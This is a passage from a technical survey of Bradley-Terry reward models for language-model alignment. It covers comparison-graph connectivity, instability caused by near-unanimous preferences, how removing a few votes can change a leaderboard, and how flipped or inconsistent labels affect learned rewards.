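where $R_{ij}$ is the effective resistance between the two items. The first term is specific to the pair. The second is the same for all pairs, and covers the bias that remains because the log-likelihood isn't exactly quadratic.

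The second term can determine whether the bound gives any guarantee. In the earlier example, people compare a very large number of responses once with A and once with B, and the estimated gap between A and B converges to 2 instead of 1. Each extra response adds another route between A and B, so the resistance between them tends to zero, and so does the error predicted by the circuit formula. But each of the other responses still has only two labels, so $\lambda_2$ stays at 0.5 or below and the bound gives no guarantee.

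In a well-connected network where people compare each pair at most once, the error in the estimated gap between two items depends mainly on how many opponents each item has. Han and colleagues show that if each link has a conductance of 1, the resistance between items $i$ and $j$ is close to $1/d_i + 1/d_j$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their numbers of opponents. When the items are equally good, each link has a conductance of 1/4, so the resistance is four times as large. The standard error of the gap is the square root of this resistance, or about 0.66 for an item with 100 opponents and one with 10. Nearly all of that error comes from the item with 10 opponents.

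Real comparison graphs are often far from this ideal. In a graph of tennis matches shown by Fang and colleagues, players cluster by period. A champion from the 1970s never played one from the 2020s, so the estimated gap between them depends on a chain of players whose careers overlapped. Clusters do no harm if there are enough links between them. For pairs selected at random with unequal probabilities, Han and colleagues prove that all the errors tend to zero if even the least likely pair has a probability well above $(\log m)^2/m$, which is about 5% for 1,000 items, however uneven the other probabilities are.

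### From items to reward functions

We can't apply the circuit directly to most preference data for language models, because only the reward model's shared weights connect the separate pairs. Any measure of connectivity must therefore account for the reward model.

Pukdee and colleagues define such a measure for any class of reward functions. Take two functions $f$ and $g$ from the class. On the compared pairs, work out how much their score gaps differ, and average the square of the difference. Then take the responses on which the developer will use the reward, which come from a distribution $Q$, and find the variance of $f-g$ among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The connectivity degree is the lowest possible ratio of the two,

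$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim Q}\,(f(x,y)-g(x,y))\big]},$$

where $\Delta_f$ is the gap that $f$ gives to a pair. A low value means that two reward functions can nearly agree on every comparison in the data and still disagree widely when the developer uses them. If the true reward is in the class, the average squared gap error on pairs drawn from $Q$ is at most $2/\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ times the average squared error on the compared pairs.

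If each of the $m$ items has its own free score and $Q$ is uniform over the items, the connectivity degree is $m\lambda_2$, where the Laplacian weights each pair by its share of the comparisons instead of its information. For the four responses, this degree is 2.67 when people compare all six pairs, 0.78 for the chain and 0.13 for the bridge.

For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the degree is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}\Sigma_P\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}$. $\Sigma_P$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the compared pairs, where $z$ is the difference between the two responses' features, and $\Sigma_Q$ is the covariance of the features under $Q$. Suppose the only features are politeness and length, which are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1 among the responses in use. If the squared difference in the compared pairs averages 1 for politeness but 0.01 for length, the degree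 is 0.01, so a large error in the weight on length would hardly show in the data.

### Margin and connectivity

If the error in a gap is smaller than the true gap, the learned order of the two responses is correct. Pukdee and colleagues call the size of the true gap the margin, and turn this observation into a lower bound on accuracy, the share of pairs from $Q$ that the learned reward $\hat r$ ranks correctly:

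$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\Big[\Pr\big(|\Delta_{r^*}| \ge k\big) - \frac{D\cdot \text{Comp}}{k^2\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}}\Big].$$

The first term is the share of pairs whose true margin is at least $k$. The second is an upper bound on the share of pairs whose gap error is at least $k$. By Markov's inequality, that share is at most the average squared error divided by $k^2$. $D$ is a constant, and Comp grows with the flexibility of the reward functions and falls as labels are added.

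Suppose 90% of pairs have a margin of at least 0.5, 60% have a margin of at least 1, and the average squared error is at most 0.05. Setting $k = 0.5$ guarantees an accuracy of at least $0.9 - 0.2$, or 70%. If the connectivity degree halves, the limit on the squared error doubles to 0.1 and the guarantee falls to 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

The guarantee is loose, so it is more useful for identifying which factors affect the error than for predicting the error's size. Comp usually falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the bound on the typical gap error takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many at the classical rate. The bound also contains the slope of the logistic curve at the largest possible gap, which is the source of the exponential factor in the previous section.

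### Easy negatives, hard negatives and larger margins

Pukdee and colleagues tested both factors with the 16 artificial items from their earlier experiment, whose true scores lie between −1 and 1. To vary connectivity, they changed how often each response served as the negative (the rejected response). A response with true score $r^*$ appeared as a negative with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha r^*}$. Easy negatives, which have low scores, are more common when $\alpha$ is below zero, and hard negatives, which have high scores, are more common when it is above zero.

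| $\alpha$ | −16 | −4 | −0.5 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity degree | 0.033 | 0.96 | 3.97 | 3.28 | 0.49 | 0.006 |

Very easy and very hard negatives both greatly lowered connectivity. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. The estimates at the two extremes are rough, with a relative standard deviation of 96% at −16 and 44% at 16, but the drop in connectivity is far larger than this uncertainty.

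The terms "easy" and "hard" can mislead here. To keep the true scores the same, the experiment had to draw the chosen responses with probability proportional to $e^{(\alpha+1)r^*}$, nearly the same distribution as the negatives. At $\alpha = 16$, a response that scores 0.5 below another is about 3,000 times less likely to be drawn as a negative and about 4,900 times less likely as the chosen response. So almost every comparison is between two of the best responses at one extreme of $\alpha$ and two of the worst at the other. The accuracy test covers all pairs equally, including the many that the training data leave out. We therefore can't infer from this experiment what happens when a developer pairs good responses with obviously bad ones, a common way of making preference data.

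To vary the margin, the researchers replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which raised the smallest gap to 0.125. The network then ranked pairs more accurately, especially those with the smallest original gaps, but this advantage shrank as the number of training triplets grew. Even a gap of 0.125 corresponds to a preference of only 53%.

A third experiment multiplied all the true scores by a constant and then chose the negatives to make connectivity as high as possible. Connectivity rose at every scale, but accuracy improved only when the gaps between scores were large. When the gaps were small, the labels were close to random.

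### Four real datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also compared four public datasets. They trained a linear reward on 10,000 preference pairs from each, using embeddings (the numbers a language model calculates to represent a text) from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and leaving the language model unchanged. They tested all four rewards on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, with labels from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and averaged the results over five runs.

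| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity degree | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

The source of the comparisons changed accuracy by about eight points when the number of pairs, the embeddings and the test stayed the same. The standard errors are between 0.1 and 0.5 points, so random variation in training can't explain most of this difference. A developer can't assume that 10,000 pairs from one source are as useful as 10,000 from another.

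Pukdee and colleagues attribute the differences to margin and connectivity together. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, so their comparisons don't cover general instructions well. SHP has the highest connectivity, and UltraFeedback combines fairly high connectivity with the largest margins. This explanation is plausible, but four datasets can't test it properly, since two factors can account for almost any order of four results. HH-RLHF's accuracy is also 0.8 points lower than PKU-SafeRLHF's, even though HH-RLHF has a slightly larger margin and nearly four times the connectivity. That goes against the explanation, but the difference in accuracy is only a little more than its standard error.

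The datasets also differ in who labelled them and what the labellers were asked to judge. SHP's labels come from Reddit votes, while UltraFeedback's come from an AI system. Because the test labels come from a reward model, the accuracy figures measure agreement with that model, and UltraFeedback may do well partly because its labels reflect standards similar to the model's. To isolate the effect of connectivity, researchers would have to select different pairs from one dataset and keep the labelling the same.

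Both explanatory measures also have problems. The theory concerns the true reward's margins, but the table reports the learned reward's margins, which also depend on how much the weights grew during training. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with a gap of 10.8, only about one label in 47,000 would favor the lower-reward response, yet the HH-RLHF reward ranked 26% of the test pairs wrongly.

The connectivity figures are also hard to interpret because UltraFeedback scores only 0.0009 on its own test set. The version of the degree used in this test equals 1 when the training and test comparisons have the same distribution, so the score should be close to 1. Sampling error probably explains some of the difference. With 10,000 pairs and 4,096 features, the smallest eigenvalue would be about 0.13 even if the two distributions were identical, by a rough calculation that assumes Gaussian features,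 and errors in the test covariance would lower it further. The degree also depends entirely on the worst combination of features, which may have little effect on accuracy.

The degree is easiest to compute for a linear reward on fixed embeddings. Developers usually train the whole network, which can also represent every reward in the linear class. Adding functions to a class can't raise the degree, so if the degree is low for the linear reward, it is low for the full network too. The full network may still be poorly connected when the linear reward has a high degree, and the experiment doesn't show whether the four datasets would rank in the same order if the embeddings could change. The degree also depends on the responses in $Q$, which change when a developer optimises a policy against the reward.

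## Why can near-unanimous preferences make other predictions unstable?

The Bradley-Terry model can predict the preference between two responses that nobody compared by adding up the score gaps between the compared pairs that link them. If people are almost unanimous about those pairs, a change of two percentage points in one of those preferences can move the prediction from an even split to near certainty. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, work out when this happens and argue that it makes learned preferences less robust. Their mathematics is correct, but the effect looks less alarming when measured in scores than in probabilities.

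### Two preferences and the one they imply

Suppose people compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C. Log-odds add, so odds multiply:

$$\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}} = \frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}}\cdot\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}},$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that people prefer A to B. Solving for $p_{AC}$ gives

$$p_{AC} = \frac{p_{AB}\,p_{BC}}{p_{AB}\,p_{BC} + (1-p_{AB})(1-p_{BC})}.$$

To see how a small change in $p_{AB}$ affects this prediction, hold $p_{BC}$ fixed and differentiate:

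$$\frac{\partial p_{AC}}{\partial p_{AB}} = \frac{p_{BC}(1-p_{BC})}{\big[p_{AB}\,p_{BC} + (1-p_{AB})(1-p_{BC})\big]^2} = \frac{p_{AC}(1-p_{AC})}{p_{AB}(1-p_{AB})}.$$

In the last form, the slope is large when almost everyone prefers A to B, which makes the denominator tiny, while A and C are fairly close, which keeps the numerator near its maximum of 0.25. Both conditions hold only if people also strongly prefer C to B, as when they compared two good responses, A and C, only with the same bad response, B. If people strongly prefer A to B and B to C, the prediction is very stable. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, for example, the slope is only 0.02.

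Xu and Kankanhalli call $p_{AC}$ *M*-sensitive to $p_{AB}$ wherever the absolute value of this slope exceeds $M$. They focus on $M > 1$, where the prediction changes faster than the probability it depends on. They prove that the slope has no upper limit. The proof holds for any smooth, symmetric curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the score gap grows, so replacing the logistic curve with Thurstone's Gaussian one would not remove the problem.

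### A worked example

In one example, 99% of people prefer A to B, but only 2% prefer B to C. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a 0.67 probability that people prefer A to C, and this prediction changes about 22 times as fast as the probability that they prefer A to B. Two models trained on these data might learn different probabilities for A over B, each within 1% of 0.99.

| Learned probability of A over B | Score gap, A minus B | Predicted probability of A over C | Score gap, A minus C |
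|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 3.90 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.995 | 5.32 |

The paper reports the prediction in the last row as 0.96 and later as 0.95, but its own formula gives 0.995. The formula would give 0.95 if the probability of A over B were 0.999. The correct figure makes the effect larger, so the error doesn't weaken the argument.

Xu and Kankanhalli also calculate what share of all possible pairs of values for $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ is *M*-sensitive:

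$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{M-1}{M+1} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}\ln\frac{\sqrt{M}+1}{\sqrt{M}-1}.$$

This comes to 7.4% at $M = 2$, 1.2% at $M = 5$, 0.3% at $M = 10$ and 0.08% at $M = 20$. They describe the regions as not negligible even for fairly large $M$, but the formula treats every combination of the two probabilities as equally likely, which isn't true of real comparisons. When B is a poor response, A and C probably both beat it, so the sensitive combination should be more common than if the two probabilities were independent. A developer therefore can't use the formula to work out how many predictions are at risk.

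### The same example in scores

From the first row of the table to the last, the gap between A and B and the gap between A and C both grow by 5.3, so the change is not amplified from one gap to the other. This large change barely affects the probability of A over B because the logistic curve is almost flat in that range.

A shift from 0.99 to 0.9999 also raises the average training loss on the pair from 0.056 to 0.092, because the model then predicts one contrary label in 10,000 while the data contain one in 100. A shift to 0.9801 raises the loss only to 0.059. With plenty of labels and proper training, a model would be unlikely to settle on 0.9999.

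When people nearly all prefer one option to another, the estimated reward gap between the two has a large standard error. With 1,000 near-unanimous labels on A and B and another 1,000 on B and C, the estimated gap between A and C has a standard error of 0.39. The 95% interval for the probability that A is preferred to C then runs from about 0.49 to 0.81. About 30 direct comparisons of A with C would be as precise as those 2,000 indirect ones.

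The error usually changes the model's confidence in a prediction but not the order of the responses. A stays ahead of C in every row of the table, though only barely in the first. The order reverses only when the error exceeds the true gap, which would happen about 4% of the time with 1,000 labels per pair. Best-of-N would therefore usually choose correctly, but an error of 5 in the gap between two good responses would still distort a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

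### Language models trained on near-unanimous data

Xu and Kankanhalli then tested whether language models trained on such preferences behave the same way. They wrote questions asking which of two animals the model preferred, chosen from dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the chosen answers favoured the first animal over the second 99% of the time. The share that favoured the second over the third varied across datasets from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points, and no question compared the first with the third.

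They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with direct preference optimisation, using all six orders of the animals and three runs per dataset. They then asked each trained model about the missing pair 200 times. The share of answers favouring the first animal shifted from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Zephyr-7B gave similar results. When they lowered the 99% to 50%, the answers on the missing pair changed roughly in proportion to the data. The formula predicts this too, since $p_{AC}$ equals $p_{BC}$ when $p_{AB}$ is one half.

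The results match the theory only roughly. With the first preference at 0.99, the formula's prediction for the missing pair rises from 0 to 0.84 in a single step of the experiment, as the second preference goes from 0 to 0.05. Above about 0.09, the prediction changes more slowly than the second preference. Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge that some of the large changes fell outside the sensitive regions, and suggest that the language models' existing biases or difficulties in optimisation may be responsible.

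The design also allows other explanations. Questions about different pairs of animals are different prompts, and the training loss does not require log-odds to add up across prompts. The experiment therefore tests how a language model generalises as much as it tests the Bradley-Terry model. Direct preference optimisation also exaggerates preferences. With $\beta = 0.1$, as used here, and a reference policy with no preference, a fully trained policy would turn a 60% preference into a 98% one. This could produce steep changes by itself, although the gradual changes in the 50% experiment suggest it is not the whole explanation.

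### How common are such extreme preferences?

Most pairs in preference datasets have only one label, so the data can't directly show how often people are close to unanimous. Xu and Kankanhalli instead examined the probabilities that two public reward models give to the response people chose in each of 8,552 test pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Probability given to the chosen response | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model |
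|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1,184 | 22 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 363 | 62 |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 3,636 | 7,037 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 1,574 | 1,264 |
| 0.99 or more | 1,795 | 167 |

The paper concludes that strong preferences are not uncommon. This is true of the Nemotron model's predictions, with 21% in the top row of confidence, compared with 2% for the DeBERTa model. Both models scored the same pairs, so the difference comes from the scale of their scores, not from how much people agreed.

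The Nemotron model is also far too confident about this dataset. In 4,916 pairs, it gave one response a probability of at least about 0.9, but the human label contradicted it in 1,547 (31%). If its probabilities were accurate for these raters, that figure would be no more than about 10%. For the DeBERTa model, it is 6%. Part of the Nemotron model's error may come from different standards in its training data, but many of its extreme probabilities clearly don't reflect near-unanimous human preferences.

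Xu and Kankanhalli also built an example in which the order does change. A user asks for a poison that would make someone ill without killing them. The better response asks why the user wants to know, and the worse one discusses old drinks and medicines at length. The researchers added a sentence to the better response saying the assistant was not sure it wanted to tell the user, and cut the worse response to a brief suggestion of cordials or poisonous herbs.

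The added sentence lowered the probability that the Nemotron model prefers the better response over the long answer from 0.9993 to 0.982. Against the brief, harmful suggestion, the probability fell from 0.95 to 0.44, so the model now ranked that suggestion higher. Both changes correspond to a fall of about 3.3 in the better response's score. The reward model is at fault for penalising one harmless sentence so heavily, and the Bradley-Terry formula only determines how much that penalty changes the probability in each comparison.

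*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies this kind of failure. It defines a reward model as unstable on a pair if rewording that preserves the meaning can reverse which response scores higher. Its two remedies also act on the reward model. One suppresses the internal features linked to unstable scores, and the other learns a correction to the reward.

### Would weaker preferences or longer rankings help?

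According to Xu and Kankanhalli, developers can represent strong preferences faithfully and accept less robust predictions, or weaken the preferences to make the predictions more robust. They suggest that the first option may suit a model used only to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, and the second a general-purpose model. A penalty on large scores can weaken the preferences. But if it shrinks every gap between scores by the same factor, it only lowers the predicted confidence and leaves A and C in the same order, even if that order is wrong.

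They also suggest collecting rankings of three or more responses and fitting the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to whole rankings. They prove that its sensitive regions are always smaller, at most 4.2% at $M = 2$. However, the proof concerns the probability of a complete ranking, which is usually much smaller than the probability of one preference and so has less room to change. For any two responses, the Plackett-Luce model gives the same probability as the Bradley-Terry model with the same scores. Longer rankings can still help because they contain more information, but the theorem does not show that they make predictions about pairs more stable.

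### Two votes that change a leaderboard

Near-certain outcomes can also make a ranking depend on very few labels. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader of a Bradley-Terry ranking. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two swapped two versions of GPT-4 at the top.

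The method estimates how much the gap between two models' scores would change without each vote, removes the votes with the largest effect and fits the scores again. The refit confirms every reported change, though the method may miss a smaller set of votes that would also work. The paper is inconsistent about which version of GPT-4 led at first, but both removed votes were losses to much weaker models.

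Such upsets matter because training adjusts scores more after unexpected results. A model that scores 4 above its opponent should win 98% of the time. Training raises its score in proportion to 0.018 after a win and lowers it in proportion to 0.982 after a loss, so one loss offsets about 55 wins. When GPT-5.1 reviewed the two pairs of answers, it preferred the stronger model's answer both times. In *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (MIT News, 2026), Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers, said the voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

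Still, removing two votes can change the leader only if the leading models are almost tied. The average model in this dataset took part in about 1,800 votes. If each vote carried information of 0.2, removing two upsets would raise a model's score by about 0.006. With a gap that small, the higher-scoring model would win about 50.1% of direct votes between the two, and it would take around half a million such votes to tell them apart. When Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the second-placed model, they then had to remove 38 votes, instead of two, to change the leader.

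They repeated the test on other rankings, including one of basketball teams.

| Ranking | Votes or games | Removals that change the leader | Removals that change the leading group | Leader unchanged after random removal of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 29 | 77% of runs |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 75 | 100% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 | 100% |
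| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 | 100% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 | 100% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 100% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | not reported | 100% |

The leading group contains every model whose confidence interval overlaps the leader's enough to count as tied in the ranking. Changing this group usually takes more removals, but on Search Arena it takes fewer because, as with any sharp cut-off, a model can fall just inside or outside the boundary. The last column shows that random losses of data rarely matter, even when they are hundreds of times larger than the worst-case removal.

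MT-bench was the most robust of the language model rankings. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because it uses expert raters and carefully designed questions. Another possible explanation is that it compares only six models, whose scores may be further apart.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, confirmed the basic finding with a different search method. On the same Chatbot Arena data, they changed the leader by removing five votes or reversing three. They also applied a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model has to overtake the other by enough that their confidence intervals don't overlap. This took 13 times as many changes on average, though in several datasets changing no more than 5% of the votes was still enough. Random changes barely affected the overall order.

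Some rankings hold up under other checks. *DashArena* (2026) ranks eight language models on building data dashboards, using 3,325 preferences from an AI judge. The order stayed the same when the researchers replaced the logistic curve with a Gaussian one or ranked the models by average win rate. Leaving out one topic at a time moved no model by more than two places. The top group was stable, and only the order of the closely matched models in the middle remained unresolved. These checks didn't involve searching for the votes that most affect the ranking, so they don't contradict Huang and colleagues.

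### Ranking a few models and learning a reward

A leaderboard scores each of a few dozen models separately, based on many votes, and highlights one discrete result, which model ranks first. A reward model learns from pairs with one label each, and because its weights are shared, each label affects the rewards of many responses. Removing a few labels should therefore change many rewards slightly, and a reward model has no single top rank that the removal could change.

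A small experiment in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) supports this. They trained a reward model with a 1-billion-parameter Llama base on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, estimated how each pair affected the loss on 100 validation pairs, and retrained without the most harmful 10%. Test accuracy rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell to chance only when they removed the most helpful 30%, chosen by how closely each pair's gradient matched the gradients on the validation pairs.

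However, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias measured average accuracy over 1,000 test pairs, which could hide large changes on a few prompts. Best-of-N also selects one response for each prompt, and when the top two have almost equal scores, a few labels could change which one it selects. The wrong choice matters little if the responses really are almost equally good. It matters more if their scores are close only because the reward model has misjudged one of them, as it did with the reply about poison.

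## What do wrong or inconsistent labels do to the learned reward?

Raters sometimes record the opposite of what they think, and they often disagree with one another. The effect on the learned reward depends on the cause. Random labeling mistakes mostly shrink the gaps between scores, and a developer who knows how common they are can correct for them. A bias that raters share changes which responses score highest, and with more labels the reward model only learns that bias more precisely.

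### Four different things called noise

The Bradley-Terry model gives the lower-scoring response some chance of being preferred, so a label that favours it need not be a mistake. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from a Bradley-Terry model differed from the noiseless labels.

A random flip is an error in which the rater prefers A but clicks on B, with the same probability for every pair.

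People can label pairs differently without anyone making an error. Pooling their labels can still produce preferences that no set of scores fits. In that case, if all pairs are equally common, the fitted order follows the Borda count. Disagreement can also produce the same pooled preferences as random flips. In the earlier example where half the raters chose at random, the pooled preferences were the same as if everyone had shared the other half's scores and a quarter of the labels had been flipped at random.

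Systematic error favours some responses for the wrong reason. Suppose every extra 100 words adds 1 to the log-odds that raters choose a response. A response that is truly better by 0.5 but 100 words shorter then scores 0.5 lower than the longer one. These labels fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with length as part of the reward, so a test on new labels from the same raters would not reveal the bias.

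Software bugs can also cause systematic errors. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people found only by inspecting the data months after its release. Correcting the ratings changed which response was preferred in nearly half of all examples.

### What random flips do to the gaps

Suppose each label comes out reversed with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of everything else. A label favours A if the rater chose A and no flip occurred, or if the rater chose B and a flip did. The preference $p$ therefore becomes

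$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p.$$

If 20% of the labels are flipped ($\varepsilon = 0.2$), a preference probability of $p = 0.9$ becomes $p' = 0.74$, and the reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, $p'$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$, so every pair that people compare keeps its order.

Large gaps shrink more than small ones. No observed preference can exceed $1-\varepsilon$, which limits the observed gap to $\log 4$, or 1.39, when $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The last column of the table assumes that the developer knows the flip rate and wants to estimate the true gap as precisely as with clean labels.

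| True gap | True preference | Observed preference | Observed gap | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 2.9 times |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 3.3 times |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 5.2 times |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 26 times |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 9,800 times |

For nearly equal responses, a small change in the true gap moves the observed preference only $1-2\varepsilon$ times as far as it would without flips. The information in each label falls by the square of that factor. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, each label carries 0.36 times as much information as a clean one, so about 2.8 times as many labels are needed. Distinguishing a preference of 0.55 from an even split then takes about 1,100 labels instead of 400. When people are almost unanimous, flips increase the number of labels needed by much more, because they outnumber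 the few genuine contrary labels that determine the size of the gap.

Data with flipped labels also no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.9 each, and A to C with probability 0.988, as the model predicts. Flipping 20% of the labels at random changes these probabilities to 0.74, 0.74 and 0.79. But under the model, probabilities of 0.74 for A over B and B over C imply 0.89 for A over C. Pukdee and colleagues proved that training then finds the closest fit. With unlimited labels spread equally over the three pairs, that fit has a reward gap of 0.82 between A and B and between B and C, and predicts probabilities of 0.69, 0.69 and 0.84.

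This misfit can reverse the order of two responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose A's true score is 5 above C's, and B's is 4.4 above C's. People compare A with C, B with D, and D with C, where D's true score is halfway between B's and C's. With unlimited labels and 20% of them flipped, A's learned score is 1.36 above C's, while B's is 2.09 above C's. B now ranks ahead of A because its gap from C is learned as two smaller gaps, which the flips shrink proportionally less than one large gap.

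### How often do raters agree?

Developers rarely know the flip rate, so they usually judge it by how often two people agree about the same pair. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites older figures of 76% agreement for summaries and 73% for responses to general instructions. For HH-RLHF, Wu cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. In his 2026 study, 50 online participants agreed with that dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

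We can't infer error rates from these agreement figures, because people can disagree without mislabeling. If two people independently choose A with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement would therefore be about 73% if people preferred one option with probability 0.84 on every pair and made no labeling mistakes. It would also be about 73% if everyone held the same opinion and 16% of labels were flipped at random. *Diverging Preferences* (2025), which Wu cites, found disagreement in more than 30% of examples, with systematic rather than random causes.

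Asking raters to justify their labels may not catch mistakes. In 200 trials, Wu showed participants the response they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. Participants didn't notice the switch in 91% of trials, and some praised details of the rejected response. The page no longer showed the response they had chosen, so they couldn't repeat the comparison. The experiment doesn't measure how often people give wrong labels.

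### Experiments that flip labels on purpose

Researchers can control the flip rate by reversing labels themselves. Shen and colleagues used the effect of flipped labels as one of three measures for comparing preference datasets. The other two are how much accuracy grows with the number of pairs and how different the two responses in each pair are. They trained reward models from four base models on four datasets, then repeated the training with 30% of the labels flipped. The table shows how much of the peak accuracy remained.

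| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped. The percentages understate the losses, because random guessing is right half the time. If a clean model were right on 70% of pairs, guessing would reach 71% of that accuracy. On that assumption, the 92.7% in the first column corresponds to an accuracy of 65%, which loses a quarter of the clean model's advantage over guessing, and the 78.9% corresponds to an accuracy of 55%.

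Shen and colleagues measured how different two responses are by comparing their embeddings. HH-RLHF has many more similar pairs than UltraFeedback, and the probabilities predicted by models trained on it moved towards 0.5 faster as more labels were flipped. Shen and colleagues suggest this may be because HH-RLHF contained more wrong labels to begin with. The similar pairs could also explain it, since the true reward gaps between their responses are probably smaller. Training only on dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest model but made little difference to those with a billion parameters or more.

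Wu flipped between 10% and 50% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and trained two networks, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. With 10% flips, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. It stayed above 61% with 30% flips and reached chance at 50%. The average score gap fell much sooner, to half its original size at 16% flips for DeBERTa and at 33% for Gemma. The formula above predicts that small gaps halve at 25% flips and large ones earlier, so Gemma's gap shrank less than predicted. But the formula assumes that training has converged, and Wu made only one pass through the data.

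Wu also chose which 30% of pairs to flip by the size of their score gaps. Flipping the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly eliminated the learned gaps and changed DeBERTa's ranking on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when he flipped those with the largest gaps. This is surprising because, if the reward were a weight on a single feature and the differences in that feature followed a bell curve, flipping the 30% of pairs with the largest differences would turn the weight negative, while flipping the 30% with the smallest would hardly matter. He found the same pattern in both networks, but the result needs independent replication before developers treat errors on close pairs as more harmful.

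In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a gold reward model labelled 40,000 pairs and chose the better response with probability $\sigma(c\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is how much higher the gold model scored it. Lowering $c$ from 10 to 0.5 raised the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. Most of these errors fall on close pairs, and the labels still fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with every gap multiplied by $c$, so a 38% error rate here is very different from flipping 38% of labels at random. In best-of-500 selection, Bradley-Terry reward models did better than classifiers when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased.

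*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compares random labels with a systematic shift in ratings. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 84.3% without noise and between 80.8% and 84.6% under the shifts. It fell gradually as the share of random labels grew, reaching 53.2% when all of them were random. A random label is wrong half the time, so this is equivalent to flipping 50% of the labels. Other systematic errors can still do harm. A preference for length changes the order of responses, while a change in how raters use a scale may not.

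### Why accuracy can hide the damage

Accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher, so shrinking the gap doesn't affect it until sampling error is large enough to reverse the order. Newly wrong and newly right pairs also cancel out in the accuracy figure. With 10% of labels flipped, Wu's DeBERTa model ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have changed from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. The flips may not have caused all these changes, because two clean models with different random starts would also disagree on some pairs.

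In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a developer could lower $\beta$ to compensate if all reward gaps shrank by the same factor, but flipped labels shrink larger gaps proportionally more. When 20% of labels are flipped, true gaps of 1 and 4 become 0.57 and 1.32. The larger gap is then only 2.3 times the smaller one instead of four times, so the trained policy avoids terrible responses less strongly, relative to mediocre ones, than it should.

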